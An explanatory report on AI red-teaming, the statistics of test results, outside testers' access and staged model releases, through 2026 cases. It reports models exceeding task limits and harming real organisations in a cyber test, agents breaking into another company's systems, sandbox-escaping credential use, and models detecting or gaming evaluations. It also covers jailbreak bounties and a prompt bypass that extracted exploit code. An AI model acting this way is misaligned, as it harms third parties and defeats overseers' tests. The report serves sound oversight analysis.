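Automated attackers are language models that write prompts, read the replies and try again. They can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them on each new snapshot, which suits a company that releases a model every few weeks. But they may keep producing variations on familiar attacks and miss unusual ones that a person might think of. Companies also use them to look for bad behaviour that no user asked for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes such "adversarial auditing" alongside fixed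 tests and monitoring of models in training and use.

Government institutes have no product to sell, and they can draw on state expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They often test model versions that the public cannot get. In one AISI exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

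The incident revealed something important about the model, but the test itself did harm, which shows that an outside tester's independence doesn't guarantee that its precautions are good enough. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By October it could resume most of its testing.

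### What a clean result means in numbers

Suppose attackers make n attempts and every one fails. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible value of p is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n attempts without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three, and the approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

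| Clean attempts | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | less than 0.01% |

A thousand attempts without a failure still allow a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts on average would pass such a test more than a third of the time. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

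Real attackers learn from each refusal and adjust the next prompt, so their chance of success can rise as they go. Even if it stays at 0.1% per attempt, somebody who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also share what works. If one wording in a million gets past a safeguard, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but once somebody posts it online, anyone can copy it.

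Testers may also repeat themselves, in which case their attempts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose ten people make 100 attempts each, and the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.5 because each person keeps returning to the same few ideas. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the total by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 1,000 attempts then count as about 20 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 15%.

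A test by skilled attackers, on the other hand, overstates how often a safeguard would fail in ordinary use, because most users never attack the model. The figure of 3,000 failures in a million uses holds only if those uses resemble the attempts in the test.

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty when they do find failures. AISI recorded 9 incidents in 43 runs (21%), but if the runs were independent, the true rate for that test could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. The rate could be very different for another task or without internet access.

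### Anthropic's exercises from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic described an early large exercise in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Crowdworkers talked to models and tried to draw harmful replies from them. The researchers compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, in four types:

- a plain language model;
- a model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless;
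- a model that generated several answers and used a scoring system to pick the least harmful;
- a model trained on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Of the four types of model Anthropic tested, only the one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as it grew. The harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical content. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks, so other researchers could analyse them and disagree with its conclusions.

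By early 2025 Anthropic was testing safeguards as well as models. Its constitutional classifiers screen prompts and answers for forbidden content. They are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden material. Before publishing *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company invited people to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months, for a reward of up to $15,000. They were given ten forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to all of them, but nobody found one.

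The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more usable version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published the result and paid the winners $55,000.

The clean result from the first exercise therefore predicted the second poorly, partly because Anthropic had changed the system to refuse less. A pass applies to the version that testers attacked, and even a sensible change can make a later version fail.

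The newest comparable exercise with published totals dates from January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds linear probes to the classifiers. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts, and Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, supported the human red-teaming, and AISI, CAISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked various versions. With one success instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, which gives an upper bound of 24 successes per million attempts. But the attempts were hardly independent, so the hours are probably more informative, since they give a rough idea of how much work an attack would take.

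Anthropic's next major test, of Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, combined attacks by its own staff, AISI, other outside testers and members of the public in a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they report. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This is more useful than "no jailbreak found", but it would be more useful still if it included how many hours the testers spent.

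### What outside testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models. Testers previously had several months, including six for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported concerns that testers often worked on earlier versions of the models than those released to the public.

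OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. It described the earlier versions as basically identical to the released ones. Automation can speed up known tests, but it helps less in finding dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. The GPT-4 tester said the extra months had been useful for finding such dangers.

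The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, later compared the terms companies gave outside testers. Its review covers models from 2025 and relies partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Company and model | Longest outside access before release | Version and safeguards | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No total given; AISI got access about a week before release | Early snapshots | After company review and possible redaction |
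| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Early and final versions, with access up to a helpful-only model | After company review; without approval for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | A preview version with safety filters off | Google's own experts review the results and write the report |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | The released version in the final round; access up to a helpful-only model | After company review and possible redaction |
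| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No total given | Access up to a helpful-only model | Without approval after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI gave testers two to three weeks with GPT-5, longer than the few days the Financial Times reported but far shorter than the six months for GPT-4. These figures are for the tester with the longest access, and others may have had much less.

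The value of outside testing depends on more than time. xAI's terms look the most generous of the American companies', but it did not name its testers, so nobody can ask them how the work went. Google DeepMind did not name its testers either. OpenAI named its testers and let METR publish a full report, but kept the final say over what went into its system card. Its outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

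Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a final version shortly before release comes too late to catch dangers in a company's internal use. It cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The Financial Times had reported the opposite worry, that testers saw only early versions. Both worries are reasonable, because early tests can protect the company and the people its internal systems might reach, but only a test of the final version covers what customers will use.

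Recent practice still varies from one release to the next. METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 without pay and dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before the public release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That judgement rested mainly on one benchmark task and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this in a note on its independence, which is more than most testers disclose.

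AISI's access has been less steady. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 before release, but not Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations at the time, so that restriction alone does not explain the change. AISI then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides each time whether the government may test its model.

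### Reading the figures for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 seem to show a large improvement over Mythos 5. The company placed models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, which it had deliberately weakened. It then counted how often they used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

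The fall from 39% is too large to be chance, even if Anthropic ran only 100 scenarios per model. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little. With 1,000 independent scenarios per model, chance could easily produce a difference of 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model before a gap of 0.2 points could be distinguished from chance.

The 3.1% figure also doesn't measure how often the model breaks out of its sandbox in ordinary jobs, because Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose and most real tasks give the model less reason to break out. The figure counts a harmless look at a stray file the same as the use of a stolen password, so readers can't tell how serious the incidents were unless the company reports severity separately. The improvement may be narrower than it looks if training included situations similar to the test.

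The hardest problem is evaluation awareness. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI tested a pre-release version and found that it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

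The 96% figure comes from AISI's scenarios, not from Anthropic's sandbox tests. It counts how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than believing it. The model's suspicion was correct, and the figure does not mean that it behaved differently in nearly every test. Anthropic's white-box score, 43% for Mythos 5.2, is stricter because the awareness must appear to have shaped something the model did. That score was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, as cheema notes.

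This awareness could have raised or lowered the sandbox result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If awareness lowered the sandbox figure by the same proportion as it did for Fable 5.2, the 3.1% would have been about 15% without it. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative and chose a prompt change that earlier work had suggested would be revealing.

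In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they compared behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real use. The tasks were long, and in each the agent met a warning, restriction or other obstacle. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true aim changed the results substantially, and giving it a false aim moved them the opposite way. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might, for example, push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

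These findings are compatible, because the models and tasks differ and a model's guess about what a test rewards may affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested. They also rule out a simple correction for test awareness, such as doubling every failure rate. Apollo Research (2026) warns of the worst case, a model that can deceive its developers and behaves well only when it recognises a test. More tests of the same kind wouldn't expose such a model, but comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use might. OpenAI has started to track that difference directly.

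The sandbox figures are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves much better than Mythos 5 in this test, but weaker evidence about how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent exercises and research and found that significant questions remained about what AI red-teaming means. They argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theater, a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them. But they accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

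Microsoft's red team wrote its paper partly to answer such doubts. The team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current practice and offers case studies of attacks on real products. Microsoft is defending its own work, but other companies' records support the basic point that these exercises find real faults. Participants broke Anthropic's improved classifiers in 2025. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files elsewhere, and Anthropic published the incident, which it rated low in severity. A company that ran these exercises only for show would have little reason to invite or report such findings.

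*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes a different criticism, which the defenders' examples don't answer. It argues that red-teaming is a necessary but small part of a larger set of tools, and that current efforts focus too much on technical flaws in models. The AISI incident supports this criticism. Mythos 5 behaved badly, but it could reach real organisations because the test gave it internet access and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time, and attacking the model harder would not have fixed either problem.

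The charge that red-teaming is theater is strongest against the way companies cite it in public. A statement that "external experts red-teamed the model" could describe months of work on a version without safeguards, or a few days of sending prompts to an early snapshot. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises. If companies published their answers, readers could tell these cases apart, and attackers would gain very little.

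## Staged release: limiting who can use a model, and deciding when to widen access

After a company has red-teamed its model and fixed what it could, it still has to decide who may use it. Staged release splits this decision into several smaller ones, and it works only if the company learns something at each stage and can still act on what it learns.

### Five stages, and what a company can undo at each

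Access usually widens in the order below, though companies often skip or merge stages.

| Stage | What the company can still undo | What it can learn | What should justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | It can switch the model off without affecting customers | What the model can do, and how it behaves in real work | Tests of dangerous capabilities, and good protection for the weights |
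| Selected testers | It can end their access, but they keep what they learned | Weaknesses that its own staff missed | Fixes for serious faults, and a retest |
| Vetted organisations | It can end their access and enforce a contract | How useful the model is, and how often safeguards block honest work | Safeguards that hold against skilled strangers, and a way to spot misuse |
| General access | It can tighten safeguards or withdraw the model | Rare kinds of misuse and new jailbreaks | Evidence that the model would be acceptable with no safeguards at all |
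| Public weights | Nothing that people have already downloaded | What outside researchers publish, but little about how people use the model | (No further stage) |

A model is in use well before the public hears of it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its staff and many of its partners had already been using it for several weeks. A company can easily shut a model down during this period, but it cannot undo a theft of the weights or any damage the model has done. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and limits on customers' access would not have prevented that.

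If a model runs on the company's own servers, general access is easier to reverse than it looks, because the company can withdraw the model from every customer in a day. But it can't take back the answers customers already have, and a competitor may have used those answers to train another model, a practice called distillation.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can undo the release. People copy the files and run the model on their own machines, where they can train it to stop refusing requests. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. The decision to publish therefore has to rest on red-team results for the model without its safeguards.

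A company also learns more about usefulness than about misuse from a small preview. Suppose one user in 10,000 would find a way round a safeguard. A preview with 200 randomly chosen users has a 2% chance of including such a person, while a general release to a million people would include about 100. Vetting, which is meant to keep such people out, lowers the 2% further. A trouble-free preview is therefore weak evidence that a general release will go well, and the company has to rely on red-teaming to find the weaknesses that the preview misses.

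### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company published the weights of four versions, each two to three times the size of the one before:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.558 billion |

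OpenAI expected larger models to write more coherent text and worried that people would misuse them, for example to produce convincing falsehoods in bulk. Its researchers wrote in a paper that VentureBeat quotes, "By staggering releases, we allow time for risk analyses". They planned to use what they learned from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones. OpenAI could not undo a release, because it was publishing the weights, but it could still hold back the next size.

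In August, OpenAI (2019) said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, but that findings from a research partner or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. This was close to a public condition for the next stage, but OpenAI did not say how much misuse would stop the release, so outsiders could not have told whether the condition had been met.

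When OpenAI released the final version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This finding is weaker than it sounds because users ran the model on their own computers, where OpenAI could not watch them. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and that determined people could build a similar model without any release. Through its monitoring, OpenAI also found that the larger models' text was harder for a detector to recognise, but that training detectors on this text made them more accurate and robust.

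OpenAI concluded that staged release combined with sharing models with partners was likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Others suspected that it was a publicity exercise. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had itself used staged release for its language model, Grover. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

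Clark's defence doesn't depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous, and the evidence never showed that it was. The lack of visible misuse is as consistent with a harmless model as with a successful precaution. As a rehearsal, the staged release took little effort, and it left a public record of dates, reasons and results that later releases can be compared with.

Most of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 in 2023 came before the launch, during months of testing. OpenAI then offered the model through its own servers and kept the weights private, so it could keep changing the safeguards after release. Since then, companies that sell closed models have staged access mainly by limiting which users get it first, and much less by releasing smaller models before larger ones.

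### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only as far as the third stage, vetted organisations. It had found that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it expected other developers to reach the same level soon. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan to give the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools.

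The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output.

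Anthropic made this decision itself, while discussing the model's abilities with US officials. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer models of that class to everyone eventually. It first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to test on a less risky Opus model. It set no minimum success rate for these safeguards.

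Outsiders could check part of the case for restricting the model, because Anthropic described three flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and it let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

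For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Changing one character of the document changes the hash, and nobody can work out the text from the hash. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had exactly that text in April. This is an unusually good way to make a claim checkable without helping attackers. It can show that the flaws were real and when Anthropic knew of them, but not how many a weaker model would also have found.

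### From restricted to general access in nine weeks

By 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. A week later it released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

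It did so by offering one underlying model under two names. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted. The version released to everyone, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic set the classifiers broadly enough that they also caught some harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

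Anthropic published its evidence for the wider release in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). More than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. One outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and released the model despite this finding.

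The announcement contains two standards for that choice. Anthropic recalled that it had wanted safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". It then wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that its goal was to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. The second standard is more realistic and easier to meet. Because Anthropic had published no figure in April, an outsider can't tell how much of the change in nine weeks came from better safeguards and how much from a different standard. Anthropic does say it doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch.

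### The withdrawal of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, a US government export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everybody. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not give details of the national security concern.

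The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. Their prompts had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could produce the demonstration.

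If Anthropic is right, the government removed a model from the market for a capability that competitors' customers already had. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with Amazon's prompts could in principle check its argument by repeating the comparison on the other models. The government gave the public no comparable evidence to check.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also interrupts more ordinary programming work. It also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

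The return had conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the restrictions ended after Anthropic made several commitments, including to detect and address security problems proactively. Anthropic's own list includes early government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and computing power for government research.

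Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's work for the Pentagon, which made it hard to know whether safety was the motive. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

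The episode is also the best available evidence that a company can reverse general access. Anthropic was told to withdraw a model that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people, and did so the same day. But the same order also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to defend software. They could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

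### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished federal framework

Two weeks later, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that no American AI company had received such a request before a release.

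OpenAI opened a preview on 26 June to around 20 companies, but it is unclear who chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government, which does not necessarily mean that it asked for permission.

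OpenAI also gave two reasons for starting with a small release. The first was that the government had asked for it, though OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The second was uncertainty, since OpenAI's tests could not capture every use of the models. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had not reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

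Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter, calling the limited preview "bad news" and saying the company had planned an open launch. This suggests that OpenAI limited access because the government asked it to. A reader who took the phased release as a sign of OpenAI's restraint would have credited the company for following a government request.

The limited stage lasted 13 days. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports, one day after news that the administration had given its approval. The public reason for the restriction was "security concerns", which is too vague for an outsider to judge whether the extra testing resolved them.

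The administration was meanwhile writing a general procedure. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Developers may also work with the government to choose those partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency was to develop the framework.

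The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, but it did not publish the text. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the result is a licensing system in all but name. He bases this on the sequence of events. According to the executive order, it created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the government forced two models off the market. The next company it asked to hold back did so, then waited for approval. Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a developer who has watched all of them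 will treat a request as an order. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The argument is persuasive for June and July 2026 but harder to judge for later releases, because the public doesn't know which of them went through the framework or what would count as failing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to outside testing because AISI, one of the few bodies that regularly test unreleased models, is part of a foreign government.

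### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: one model at two access levels

Anthropic kept the two-name arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2, and released 5.2 on 9 November. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, and organisations have to apply for it through one of two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme has had three tiers of access since October, and the Glasswing partners moved into one of them.

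When the safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2, the request goes to a weaker model. On most of Anthropic's applications, that model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, while companies that build on Fable 5.2 have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* justifies this by citing the risk that people could otherwise use the model to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. By default, the company keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

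Outside their restricted subjects, the two versions are nearly identical. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic therefore withholds a few abilities and sells the rest, which costs it much less than withholding the whole model, as it did in April.

Any researcher with an account can test whether Fable 5.2's safeguards hold, but outsiders can't see how Anthropic judges applications for Mythos 5.2 or what approved organisations do with it.

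The benchmark figures in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also show how quickly restricted abilities spread to other models. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5, a model on general sale that Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. It outscored Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations a few months earlier, and only Opus 5.5's safeguards kept customers from using this ability. Restricting one model is of little use unless every new model with the same ability also has safeguards.

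### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing knowledge before publishing weights

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, could not rely on classifiers or lists of approved customers for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it was going to publish the weights. Instead, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

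Moonshot released the model on 23 October, and the weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot could have withheld the weights during those twelve days, but it can no longer recall them, even if it publishes better versions.

Filtering has one advantage over a classifier, because a clever prompt can't unlock knowledge the model never acquired. But people who have the weights can train the model on the missing material, and Moonshot can't respond as Anthropic did in June, when it changed Fable 5's safeguards for every user within weeks. Public weights do make the result easier to check, since anyone with enough computing power can measure the 81%. Confirming that the filtering caused the drop would also require the unfiltered version.

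### Publicity, favouritism and the value of a few months

InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit thread in which people asked whether the warnings about Mythos Preview were marketing and recalled GPT-2, which had raised the same suspicion. A company does gain attention by calling a model too dangerous to sell. It may also limit access because it lacks computing capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned subscribers that it might not have enough capacity to keep the model in their plans. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is limiting access for this reason or out of caution.

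Marketing does not fully explain the restriction on Mythos Preview, though. OpenAI had only a forecast of misuse in 2019, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in widely used software that other people then repaired. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, concluded on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before. Publicity may have been a welcome side effect, but the company also gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model.

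Restricting access to a model gains little time if competitors catch up quickly, as they did with Mythos Preview. On 26 June, 80 days after Mythos Preview was announced, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on a test of exploiting software flaws while using about a third as many output tokens. That is one benchmark, run by OpenAI, but the result fits Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread.

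The best reply is that a repaired flaw stays repaired, whoever gets a powerful model afterwards, so even ten or eleven weeks can help a lot if defenders use them well. The benefit depends on how many serious flaws developers fixed, and how many users installed the fixes, before attackers had similar tools. The 10,000 flaws that partners had found by June measure how much work there was to do. The number of flaws fixed is more useful, and in April Anthropic promised to report on the fixes within 90 days.

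A company that limits access to a model also decides who gets an advantage from it. Anthropic's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and small security firms that compete with partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had reason to feel left out. Anthropic later extended the project to more than fifteen countries and opened an application process, which is fairer than invitation alone.

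The same power is more worrying when a government holds it. Conner imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and rejects the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that this has happened, but under an unpublished framework the public could not find out. Companies and governments could reduce the problem without revealing anything useful to attackers by publishing their criteria for access, how many applicants they reject and why.

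## How safety work becomes a public signal, and when the signal is informative

People who cannot inspect an AI company's models often judge the company by its public acts, such as withholding a product or publishing an embarrassing test result. Economists call an act a signal when it gives an audience information about something hidden, here how careful the company is. A careless company also wants to seem careful, so the act is informative only if a careless company would not copy it.

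### When an act separates careful companies from careless ones

Suppose there are two types of company, careful and careless, and outsiders can't tell them apart. A company that people believe to be careful earns extra profit, the reward. An act separates the two types when:

cost to a careful company < reward for being believed < cost to a careless company

The table uses invented figures for a company that can either offer to compensate customers for every serious safety failure or just announce that outside experts tested its model. A careless company expects more failures than a careful one, so the compensation offer costs it more.

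| Act | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Reward | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering compensation | $40 million | $150 million | $100 million | Only the careful company |
| Announcing outside tests | $5 million | $8 million | $100 million | Both |
| Offering compensation, with a larger reward | $40 million | $150 million | $200 million | Both |

In the first row, the careful company gains $60 million and the careless one would lose $50 million, so customers can trust the offer. In the second row, both companies profit from the announcement, so customers learn nothing from it. The third row has the same offer as the first but twice the reward, so the careless company would now profit from imitating the careful one. A signal that worked when few people cared about AI safety can stop working once a safety reputation is worth a lot of money.

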